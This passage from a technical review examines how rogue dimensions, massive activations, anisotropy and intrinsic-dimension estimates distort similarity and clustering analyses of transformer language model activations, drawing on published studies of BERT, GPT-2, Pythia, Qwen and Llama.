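| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 |
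| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 |

In XLNet's layer 11, a single coordinate accounts for over 99% of the expected cosine similarity between two random tokens. When the researchers removed the five largest coordinates, the mean cosine similarity fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They concluded that the narrow cone is an artefact of a few coordinates, not a property of the whole space.

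Removing the same five coordinates overturned one of Ethayarajh's findings, that in the upper layers of GPT-2 two occurrences of a word are hardly more similar than two random tokens. After the removal, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random pairs at every layer.

### Which pairs look similar

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these coordinates also determine which pairs score high. They removed the largest coordinate, recomputed the cosines of the same 500,000 pairs and correlated them with the originals. The last column of the table gives the squared correlation, r². The other coordinates account for nearly all of the differences between pairs when r² is near 1, and almost none when it is near 0, as in layer 12 of XLNet (0.028) and layer 11 of BERT (0.046).

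In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates supply 81% of the mean cosine, yet removing the largest leaves an r² of 0.967. Removing three brings it down to 0.352. (The published columns for three and five removed coordinates are identical in every transformer, which looks like a copying error, so the figures for one coordinate are safer to rely on.)

In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the dominant coordinate were 180 on every token, the mean cosine similarity would be about 0.99. The measured mean is 0.88, so the coordinate is probably much smaller on some tokens, which would give them low cosine similarity to the rest.

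If 5% of tokens are odd in this way, about 10% of random pairs contain exactly one odd token and have very low cosines, while the other pairs score close to 1. Nearly all the variance in cosine comes from that split, so removing the coordinate can sharply lower r² even if the ranking among the ordinary pairs hardly changes. A low r² therefore means that one coordinate dominates the variance across the whole sample, but it doesn't measure how many comparisons that coordinate distorts.

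### Influence on the model's predictions

A measure dominated by these few coordinates would be a fair summary of the model if the model itself relied mainly on them. Timkey and van Schijndel checked this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the model's word probabilities changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions.

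In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely affected the models' predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT, where zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but much less than its share of the cosine similarity would suggest.

The test covers only the last four layers, so it can't rule out that a rogue dimension matters in earlier ones, for instance by influencing attention. It does show that, in the upper layers, two activations can have high cosine similarity because of a single dimension that the model barely uses.

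### Agreement with human judgements after standardisation

The researchers then tested whether correcting for rogue dimensions makes cosine similarity more meaningful. They used 4,577 word pairs from four standard collections, which people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, computed the cosine similarity for each pair, and correlated the results with the human ratings.

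Standardisation worked best, improving the agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary so much that they still dominate the cosines after centring. Subtracting the mean and deleting the seven largest principal components did poorly in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardisation.

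Earlier work had found almost no agreement with human ratings in the final layers of these models, and some researchers had inferred that those layers lose word meaning as they specialise in the prediction task. After standardisation, the later layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better. The later layers had retained word meaning, but a few coordinates had kept cosine similarity from detecting it.

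This is good evidence that rogue dimensions can produce a false trend across layers. It's weaker evidence about individual activations, because averaging a word over hundreds of sentences removes most of the variation between its occurrences.

### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that their rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Later work treated the response to the first position as a separate phenomenon. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026), Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu showed in 2024 that a few coordinates reach values thousands of times the median, but only on a few tokens, most often the first token or a delimiter. These massive activations appear in the early layers, stay almost constant through most of the network and hardly depend on the text.

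A rogue dimension is identified from a coordinate's values across the whole sample, whereas a massive activation is a coordinate's value at a particular token. The same coordinate can be a rogue dimension and have massive activations. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of different sequences have a mean cosine similarity above 0.99. Tokens in other positions still average 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa, so a large shared offset remains when the first token is excluded.

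The two also distort different measures. In texts of 128 tokens, only about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first token. Those pairs barely change the average cosine, but their Euclidean distances can be very large. This may explain a result from layer 9 of GPT-2. After removing the coordinate with the largest variance, distances still had an r² of 0.990 with the original distances, but after removing three coordinates, the r² was 0.002.

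Standardisation works badly when there are massive activations. If a coordinate equals 3,000 on the first token of each 128-token sequence and elsewhere varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3, its standard deviation over the whole sample is about 264. Dividing by 264 leaves the ordinary tokens with a spread of 0.01 in that coordinate, compared with about 1 in the others, which nearly removes the coordinate from the comparison. Dropping the first token of each sequence before computing the standard deviation avoids the problem.

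*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's activation is about as large as those of other tokens. RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In layer 7, this enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, because more of its length lies in the coordinates with large weights. The MLP then amplifies it to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others.

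The residual stream carries the result forward. From layer 7 on, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. The researchers found a comparable single layer in models of other sizes and families.

### How newer models differ

Results from four models of 2018 and 2019 may not hold for later ones. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared 25 models, some as recent as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They collected activations for nouns, verbs and adjectives in short texts and counted how many principal components are needed to explain a given share of the variance. The table gives their counts for 90%.

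| Model | Coordinates | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

Halfway through GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. In Llama and OLMo 2, reaching 90% takes more than 2,000 directions. Li and Subramani connect this concentration of variance with extreme activation values. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B is about 8,000, compared with about 30 to 40 in the Llama model.

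Part of this contrast may come from which tokens the researchers sampled. Llama's and Gemma's tokenizers normally insert a special start token before the text, so the massive activation falls on a token that is not a word and never enters the sample. The tokenizers for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia usually don't, so the massive activation falls on the first real word, which can enter the sample.

A few of these words are enough to make one component cover most of the variance. If 1% of the sampled words had a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the rest were near zero there, that coordinate would have a variance of about 634,000. Even if each of the other 1,535 coordinates had a standard deviation of 5, their variances would add up to only about 38,000, so one component would cover 94% of the total.

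If that is the explanation, the "1" in the table reflects a few words at the start of sentences, and we can infer little from it about how the other words are arranged. OLMo 2 fits this explanation less well, because its tokenizer doesn't normally add a start token either. But it normalises attention queries and keys, which is known to weaken massive activations. Repeating the count without the first word of each text would settle whether the explanation is right.

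A model's mean cosine also doesn't determine how many components cover most of its variance. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports both measures for 21 models, at the layer where one measure of sharing between languages peaks. Three of the models, Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B, have a mean cosine of 0.99. Two components cover 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, both from 2025, while OPT-6.7B, from 2022, requires 3,477. OPT's activations therefore share a very large mean but spread across many directions around it, and centring alone should remove most of the distortion. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 would still have nearly all their variance in two directions after centring.

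Even within one architecture, training can change how many components account for most of the variance. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, needed 20 components to account for 98% of the variance before instruction tuning and 2 afterward.

### Why Pythia looks isotropic in one study and not in another

Researchers often use Pythia, a family of open models, because it comes in many sizes with intermediate training checkpoints. Machina and Mercer (2024) reported that the large Pythia models are isotropic, which contradicted the belief that all transformers are anisotropic. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show mean cosine similarities near 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B, compared with about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models of similar size.

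The two results concern different layers. Machina and Mercer studied the model's final output vectors and attributed their isotropy to the last LayerNorm, which training had adjusted to even out the coordinates. Schulte and Rügamer's cosines leave out the last layer. Li and Subramani's counts fit this explanation, since Pythia-6.9B goes from 1,952 components to 1 and back to 1,925. These counts measure variance, not the mean, so they don't directly confirm low cosine similarity at the output, but they show that the geometry changes greatly between the middle of the model and its output.

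So the claims largely stop contradicting each other once we specify which layer each one describes. The middle layers matter more for interpretability because researchers take most of their activations from them, and Pythia is strongly anisotropic there.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes of anisotropy, and they explain different parts of it. One starts from the training objective. If h is the final activation and p(w) the probability the model gives to token w, then the gradient of the loss for that token's unembedding row is

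(p(w) − 1) h if w is the correct next token, and p(w) h otherwise.

A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly every gradient step pushes its row of the unembedding matrix slightly away from the current activation. The rows of rare tokens therefore drift in a common direction. Many models also use the unembedding matrix as their input embedding table, and in those models the drift affects activations from the first layer on.

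Under plain gradient descent, this drift can't shift the average row. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for all the rows add up to (1 − 1)h = 0. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient. This enlarges the steps for rare tokens, whose gradients are tiny, so the steps no longer cancel and the average row moves. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made this argument in 2025 and proposed Coupled Adam, a variant that uses one shared estimate for all tokens.

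Adam may also explain why the extremes sit in single coordinates. It keeps separate gradient estimates for each coordinate, so its updates depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream. Plain gradient descent does not favour any coordinate, because rotating the axes before training and rotating them back afterwards gives the same result.

At least in a small model, training with Adam causes rogue dimensions, which are a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Two engineers trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, until both reached the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is high when there are rogue dimensions, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 without it. But kurtosis would also be near 0 if one direction dominated the activations while being spread evenly over all the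 coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model trained without Adam was isotropic.

Other researchers attribute anisotropy to the architecture. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, point out that it also appears in transformers with other training objectives and in those that process other kinds of data, where word frequencies can't be the cause. The output of large Pythia models is isotropic, so a transformer need not be anisotropic in every layer, but this doesn't contradict their argument about earlier layers.

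Bernas and colleagues followed each token's input vector through training and found that the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions. The correlation between log frequency and distance was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2, but weak or absent in EuroBERT, whose training data balance languages more evenly. They also found that gradients are unusually strong in the directions that activations already occupy. That would explain how training reinforces a dominant direction, though not how the direction arises.

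Ordinary training settings can also affect anisotropy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently raise the effective rank, a count of directions similar to the participation ratio, and that weaker weight decay substantially lowers it. Neither change reliably affects performance. Two model families can therefore differ in anisotropy because of training choices that have little to do with what they represent.

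### Whether massive activations do anything

Trained models depend on massive activations, so removing them before an analysis discards part of how the model works. Sun and colleagues found that setting just the few largest values to zero makes a model collapse. This result is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's ablation, which changed only the last four layers. Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are first tokens that draw a large share of the attention whatever they contain. Shi and colleagues found that the sinks begin in the layer directly after the massive activation.

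But a model that depends on a feature after training might not have needed it if it had been trained differently. Small GPT-2 models trained with explicit biases in their attention don't develop massive activations. Shi and colleagues also found that slightly weakening the effect by masking some of the heavily weighted coordinates before attention raised Qwen3-4B's scores by up to about one percentage point on several tests.

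Vemula tried to prevent massive activations by training models with two residual streams. Layers can overwrite the first but can only add to the second, and the model reads its predictions from the second alone. The idea was that a single stream has to serve both as scratch space and as the place where the answer builds up, and that this conflict might lead the model to create a fixed large value.

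The outlier reappeared in the second stream. In the 290-million-parameter version, the largest coordinate there was 7.0 times the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model, but it was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token. When Vemula increased the penalty on writing to the stream, the ratio between the first token and the average token rose to 4.7. Vemula takes the result as evidence that massive activations serve a function.

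The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The second stream adds up copies of the first, passed through a map that starts out as the identity, and the outlier sits in the same coordinate in both, so it may have been copied from the first. A comparison model with normalised queries and keys had no first-token outlier (a ratio of 0.13) and predicted text about equally well. The largest model had only 290 million parameters, and each design was trained once. The experiments do show that massive activations come back easily, so an analyst can't assume a new architecture is free of them.

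### What these measurements leave open about clusters

None of these measurements can show how many groups the vectors form. A coordinate's share of the mean cosine is an average over pairs, so it can be the same for one smooth cloud as for ten separate clusters. A single component that covers 90% of the variance could reflect a long smooth cloud, two distant groups, or one compact group and a few extreme first tokens.

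Some rogue dimensions behave like the switching coordinate in the earlier example. When Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer, many of the plots had two peaks, one of which came from full stops or first tokens. This division is real but has little to do with the concepts researchers usually hope to find.

The dominant directions can also hide groups. In the comparison of multilingual models, linear classifiers were trained to tell ten languages apart. In the layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B where two components dominate, a classifier given only those components did no better than chance, while one given everything else was right 96 to 99% of the time. The information about language, and any clusters it forms, was therefore in the remaining 2% of the variance.

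Timkey and van Schijndel didn't cluster activations with and without the rogue dimensions, so it's still unknown how many published clusters depend on those dimensions.

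## Measurements of intrinsic dimension across layers

Intrinsic dimension (ID) describes the activations near each point, whereas a layer's mean and principal components describe all of its activations at once. Researchers estimate ID from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. Clustering methods rely on the same distances, so if the estimated ID differs between two layers, the clusters found in them may also differ.

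### How the estimators work

A smooth d-dimensional surface looks flat close to any of its points. If the sample covers the surface evenly, the number of sample points within a small distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Doubling r doubles the count on a line, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The common estimators of intrinsic dimension infer d from this growth.

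TwoNN, the simplest, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ and r₂. It assumes even density as far as the second neighbour, so the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it is closer than r₂/x is the smaller ball's share of the volume, x^(−d). In other words,

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet, 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.03 in 25. The logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so TwoNN estimates d by dividing the number of points by the sum of their logarithms. For example, three points with ratios of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 give an estimate of 3/0.326, or about 9. Individual ratios vary a lot, but with 10,000 points the random error is about 1% of the estimate.

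The maximum-likelihood estimator applies the same reasoning to k neighbours. If Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

d = (k − 1) / (log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁))

Researchers usually combine the points by averaging the inverses of these estimates and inverting the result. With k = 2, this is TwoNN.

GRIDE compares the distance to a point's 2k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its k-th, and k = 1 gives TwoNN. The median ratio is 2^(1/d) for every k, because the larger ball holds about twice as many points as the smaller one. Raising k makes the ratios less noisy and measures the data at a coarser scale. To find a stable scale, Cheng and colleagues tried successive powers of 2 and chose a k between 16 and 128 for ordinary text. Halving or doubling k hardly changed their results.

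These estimators underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew samples of 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension and found that the underestimates from TwoNN and maximum likelihood grew as the dimension rose, probably because a few thousand points cannot fill such a space. In a 50-dimensional ball, only one point in 2⁵⁰ lies within half a radius of the centre, so even the nearest neighbours are far apart and the assumption of uniform local density fails.

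Centring cannot change any of these estimates because it preserves all pairwise distances. A shared mean therefore has no effect on estimated ID, even when it makes cosine similarities high. Standardisation and whitening change distances, so they can change the estimates.

### The peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) at every layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. From each of three corpora (novels, Wikipedia and a broad mixture called the Pile), they took 50,000 passages of 20 words and punctuation marks, cut at random places. They kept only the last token's activation, because only that activation can contain information about the whole passage, and computed ID on batches of 10,000 activations.

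The estimates were in the tens at most, far below 4,096. In four of the models, they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model had a second, usually smaller peak near the end, though in OLMo it was as high as the first.

The peak depends on both the text and training. When the researchers shuffled the words of each corpus before cutting it into passages, ID stayed low in all layers, although the models and word frequencies were the same. In Pythia, ID rose at every layer during training and the profile became more peaked. The researchers describe the peak as absent from untrained models, but the earliest checkpoint they list is step 512 of 143,000, which is a barely trained model, not a randomly initialized one.

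They interpret the peak as the stage at which a model first forms an abstract analysis of its input. Small classifiers trained on the activations were most accurate within the peak at detecting scrambled word order or an out-of-place word. Accuracy at recovering a sentence's length dropped around the start of the peak. Models that predicted text better also had earlier peaks (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and prediction error). That correlation is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.01 suggests, because its 15 combinations of model and corpus include only five models.

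Part of the rise may come simply from attention adding context to each passage's last token. Many passages end in the same common word, such as "the", so these tokens have identical or nearly identical activations before the first attention layer. Adding different context to each spreads the clustered points out, which would raise the estimated ID on ordinary text even without any abstract analysis. But this doesn't explain why shuffled text, which also supplies varied context, has no such peak.

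Later studies found similar profiles in other models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used TwoNN to measure six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 100-word Wikipedia passages. All six had a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had another near the end. The replication is not fully independent, because two of the researchers also worked on the first study, but it shows that the peak still appears when k is changed from about 32 to 1.

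*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports ID estimates for smaller GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). Estimated ID peaks at about 20 to 22 between 40% and 60% of the way through the layers, then falls to between 11 and 15 in the final layers. By the formula above, the median ratio of neighbour distances is about 1.03 at the peak and between 1.05 and 1.07 at the end.

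Intrinsic dimension (ID) estimates are comparable only between layers of one model on one set of texts. Baroni and colleagues found much higher IDs for 100-word passages than for sentences of 8 to 18 words, although the short sentences also came from narrow templates. Within one template, they compared sentences that joined four clauses with "and" to sentences that nested the same clauses with "that". In most models, the two types had similar IDs in the early layers, but the nested sentences had higher IDs from around the peak onward. ID estimates can therefore depend on sentence structure even when length and vocabulary are almost the same.

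### A theorem against rising dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these profiles cannot show the true dimension of the activations. Their theorem concerns Lipschitz maps, which never stretch a distance by more than a fixed factor. Linear layers, the usual activation functions and normalisation layers are Lipschitz. Attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but not when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

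The proof that a Lipschitz layer cannot raise the dimension of its data treats dimension as a rate of growth. If the data has dimension d around a point x, the share of the data within a small distance r of x is roughly proportional to r^d. A Lipschitz map sends everything within r of x to within Lr of its image, so the ball of radius Lr around the image holds at least as large a share of the data. The constant L does not affect the growth rate as r shrinks to zero, so the dimension around the image is at most d. The same holds for a stack of such layers, so estimates that rise from layer to layer can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

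This argument is sound for an image classifier, where each layer computes an image's vector from its vector in the previous layer. It does not carry over directly to last-token activations, because the theorem requires the new activations to be a function of the old ones. For example, the last tokens of the prompts "She sat by the" and "He paid for the" have the same activation before the first attention layer and different activations after it, and a function cannot map one input to two outputs.

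The true dimension of last-token activations can rise across layers. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and the first token's activation contains a number s while the last token's contains an independent number t. The last token's activations initially lie along a line because they depend only on t. An attention head then copies s into an unused coordinate, so the last token holds (t, s) and its activations fill a plane. The copying is linear, and therefore Lipschitz, but it raises the dimension from 1 to 2.

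The theorem does apply to the whole prompt if we join the activations of all its tokens into one long vector, because each layer computes this vector from the previous layer's. In the example, the joined vector has dimension 2 at every layer. The last token's dimension can never exceed the joined vector's dimension at an earlier layer, but with 20 tokens this limit is far too high to rule out a peak.

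Schulte and Rügamer's second argument does cover last tokens. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible prompts, and each produces one activation per position. The activations at every layer therefore form a countable set, which has dimension zero.

A finite set of points has dimension zero under the definition, which lets the radius r shrink to zero. This has little bearing on the measurements, because the estimators work at the typical distance between neighbours. The dots of a printed photograph also have dimension zero if we treat them as points, but at any scale coarser than their spacing they cover a two-dimensional sheet.

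A Lipschitz map can raise the intrinsic dimension (ID) estimated from a finite sample, even though it cannot raise the Hausdorff dimension of the underlying set. For example, 1,000 points scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide have neighbour distances like those of points on a line, so their estimated ID is about 1. Stretching the width to 1 raises the estimate to about 2, though the strip was two-dimensional all along. Whitening has the same effect on a long thin cloud. A rise in estimated ID across layers therefore need not mean that the model has added degrees of freedom.

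### What the estimates follow

If the estimates don't measure true dimension, something else must cause the common profile. Schulte and Rügamer looked for that cause in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using the last tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The distances to near and far neighbours both grew with depth, and in the early layers they grew by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to both distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, if two neighbours at distances 10 and 11 both move 10 units further away, the ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If these were the median ratios, the estimated dimension would rise from about 7 to 14.

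The researchers then considered what could push the points apart in this way. The width of the activations is the same at every layer, so it can't explain a profile that changes with depth. The mean cosine between prompts was also nearly flat until the last layer. Pythia's activations have a much larger shared mean, relative to their spread, than those of Llama and Mistral, but estimated ID rises early in all three models. The lengths of the activations grew with the neighbour distances. But scaling every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios between distances unchanged, so growth in length is not enough unless it is greater in some directions than in others.

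To measure that, they computed the entropy of the eigenvalues after centring the activations. Each eigenvalue becomes a share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …), and the entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If D directions share the variance equally, the entropy S is log D, so S counts linear directions, as the participation ratio does. S rose in the early layers and fell later, closely following the estimated intrinsic dimension (ID). The two curves also matched in vision models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that ID profiles probably reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

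The match between the curves is good evidence that the two quantities change together, but the comparison did not test whether altering one changes the other. The two can also differ, since the warped ring described earlier has three equally strong linear directions but an ID of 1. One way to separate them is to estimate ID on a covariance-matched null at each layer.

### Why the same layers are also called compressed

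Other researchers describe the middle layers as compressed, which seems to contradict a peak in dimension there. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports a deep dip in the entropy of activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training, whereas Cheng and colleagues saw estimated ID grow during training in a Pythia model. Entropy stayed high across all of BERT's layers, and the curve was flatter in Mamba, a language model without attention.

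Skean and colleagues' main measure, prompt entropy, treats the tokens of one prompt as points and uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between them, without centring. The general formula has a parameter α. As α approaches 1, it becomes the entropy S above, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the uncentred participation ratio.

The choice of points matters because one of them is usually the first token, which often has a massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token is enough to produce the dip. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the largest eigenvalue is then at least

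M / (M + R)

and it is larger still if the other tokens partly align with the first. Consider 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length. They have a participation ratio of 100. Make the first vector 100 times longer, and the largest eigenvalue takes 99% of the total and the ratio falls to 1.02. Nothing about the other 99 vectors has changed.

In the layers of Pythia-410M with a massive activation, this kind of bound almost exactly matched the measured entropy. A direct test of the cause in Llama 3 8B deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the start token. The massive activation did not form, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in several stages, and the drop in entropy disappeared only when all the stages were blocked.

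| | ID in Cheng and colleagues | Entropy in Schulte and Rügamer | Prompt entropy in Skean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points compared | Last tokens of different prompts | Last tokens of different prompts | All tokens of one prompt |
| Includes the first token | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of a shared mean | None | Removed by centring | Lowers the entropy |
| Early to middle layers | High | High | Low |

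The two descriptions are therefore compatible. In the middle layers, the last tokens of different prompts spread over many directions. Within each prompt, one very large vector dominates the total, so "compressed" describes that vector more than the arrangement of the ordinary tokens.

Skean and colleagues also define a dataset entropy, which represents each prompt by the average of its token vectors. Like the ID studies, it compares different prompts, but the massive activation can still affect it. The first token's vector hardly depends on the text, so averaging adds nearly the same large offset to every prompt's vector. Without centring, this offset counts as one dominant direction. Clustering averaged activations by cosine similarity would have the same problem, and leaving out the first token would avoid most of it.

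### What higher dimension does to clusters

As the estimated ID rises, the distances from a point to its neighbours become more alike. If 10,000 points filled a 10-dimensional ball evenly, a typical point would be about 2.3 times as far from the centre as the nearest point. In 25 dimensions, it would be only 1.4 times as far. When distances are this similar, small amounts of noise can change which point is nearest.

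A higher intrinsic dimension can make real clusters look less distinct. Suppose two round groups of points have a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions, and their centres are 6 apart. The typical squared distance between two points is 2d within a group and 2d + 36 between groups. With 10 directions, points from different groups are 1.67 times as far apart as points from the same group, and with 25 they are 1.31 times as far apart. The silhouette score, a common measure of cluster quality based on this ratio, drops from about 0.40 to 0.24. A linear classifier would still assign more than 99.8% of points to the right group in both cases, because the extra directions don't bring the centres closer.

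The drop occurs because each new direction adds variance. If the same total variance within each group had been spread over 25 directions instead of 10, the silhouette score would have stayed at about 0.40, and the groups would have been slightly easier to recognise because distances within each group would have varied less. A higher ID therefore weakens clusters only when spread within the groups grows faster than the separation between them. Schulte and Rügamer's results show that distances between prompts grow in the layers where ID rises, but not how much of this growth separates groups.

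The participation ratio is the relevant quantity for cosine similarity because chance cosines between centred vectors shrink as it grows. To the extent that linear spread follows the ID profile, centred cosines should have less contrast at the ID peak than in the early or late layers.

Comparisons between layers can therefore mislead even when they use the same method. A silhouette score that falls towards the middle layers, or a similar trend in SAE features, could occur because the points spread across more dimensions, without any change in how the model groups concepts. But a high intrinsic dimension does not itself create groups, since a smooth, round cloud of points has none in either 5 or 50 dimensions.

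### Direct evidence on groups

Mabrok plotted activations from GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B at four depths using UMAP, a method that maps neighbouring points close together in two dimensions. The activations formed a diffuse cloud at layer 0, a connected cloud with some structure in the middle layers, and sharp, separate clusters at the last layer. This fits the prediction that clusters look weaker near the peak in intrinsic dimension, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the last layer groups activations by the next token the model will predict. Confident predictions did fall inside the clusters. UMAP can also exaggerate the gaps between groups. The diffuse cloud at layer 0 suggests that distance from the peak is not enough to produce clusters.

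Skean and colleagues tested every layer's averaged activations on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the last layer by 2 to 16% on average. So the middle layers can contain useful groups even if their high intrinsic dimension affects neighbour distances.

### Hubs

High dimension produces hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In high dimensions most points lie at nearly the same distance from the mean, so a point slightly closer to the mean is also slightly closer to almost every other point. It therefore enters many neighbour lists without resembling the points they belong to. A clustering method that links neighbours can join unrelated groups through a hub.

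*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, shows that hubs become more common among 20,000 random Gaussian points as their dimension increases. Hubs also occur in the vectors of trained image models. In the least affected model it tests, the most popular 1% of ImageNet pictures appear in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average picture, and 10% of all pictures appear in no list.

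In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) studied the same five language models and passages as Cheng and colleagues. They count a point as a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. Comparing activations by Euclidean distance generally produced misleading hubs, so they recommend correcting for hubs before interpreting neighbours found this way. To their surprise, the distances were not always nearly equal, so nearly equal distances cannot fully explain these hubs.

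Some hubs are informative. Nielsen and colleagues defined a passage's "neighbours" as the tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next. Every model they tested had at least one token that was a neighbour of more than 10,000 passages. These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. When Pythia's top prediction for a passage from the Pile was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% otherwise. Removing every hub before an analysis could therefore discard something the model has learned.

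Hubs can also distort the ID estimate. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, studied models' input token embedding tables, in which some rows are much shorter than the rest. Two ordinary rows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from a row near the origin. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary row are therefore all short rows at almost the same distance, so the ratios of those distances are close to 1 and the estimated ID is far too high.

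The shortest rows inflated the ID estimates enough to create a false trend. Earlier work had reported that the ID of Pythia's table grows with model size, and Quemy reproduced the rise with the maximum-likelihood estimator, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. After the shortest tenth of the rows was removed, the estimates for all sizes were between about 10 and 17. Keeping every row but scaling it to length 1 gave almost the same values, while removing a random tenth slightly raised the estimates. In Pythia-160M, putting back a quarter of the removed short rows restored all of the inflation.

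Quemy's result is for vocabulary tables rather than activations, so it doesn't show that hubs cause the mid-depth peak, but it is a reason to check. GRIDE with a larger k protects against hubs only if there are fewer hubs than k, and a few hundred were enough to distort the estimates for Quemy's tables. Repeating the layerwise estimates on activations scaled to length 1, and counting the hubs at each layer, would show whether the peak depends on them.

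## Reported clusters among sparse autoencoder features

Many of the clusters that interpretability researchers report are groups of SAE features rather than activations. Li and colleagues studied the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B at three scales. They looked for large "lobes" of features that fire in similar documents, measured the shape of the whole cloud of decoder vectors, and searched for small parallelograms such as the one formed by man, woman, king and queen.

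### Lobes of features that fire together

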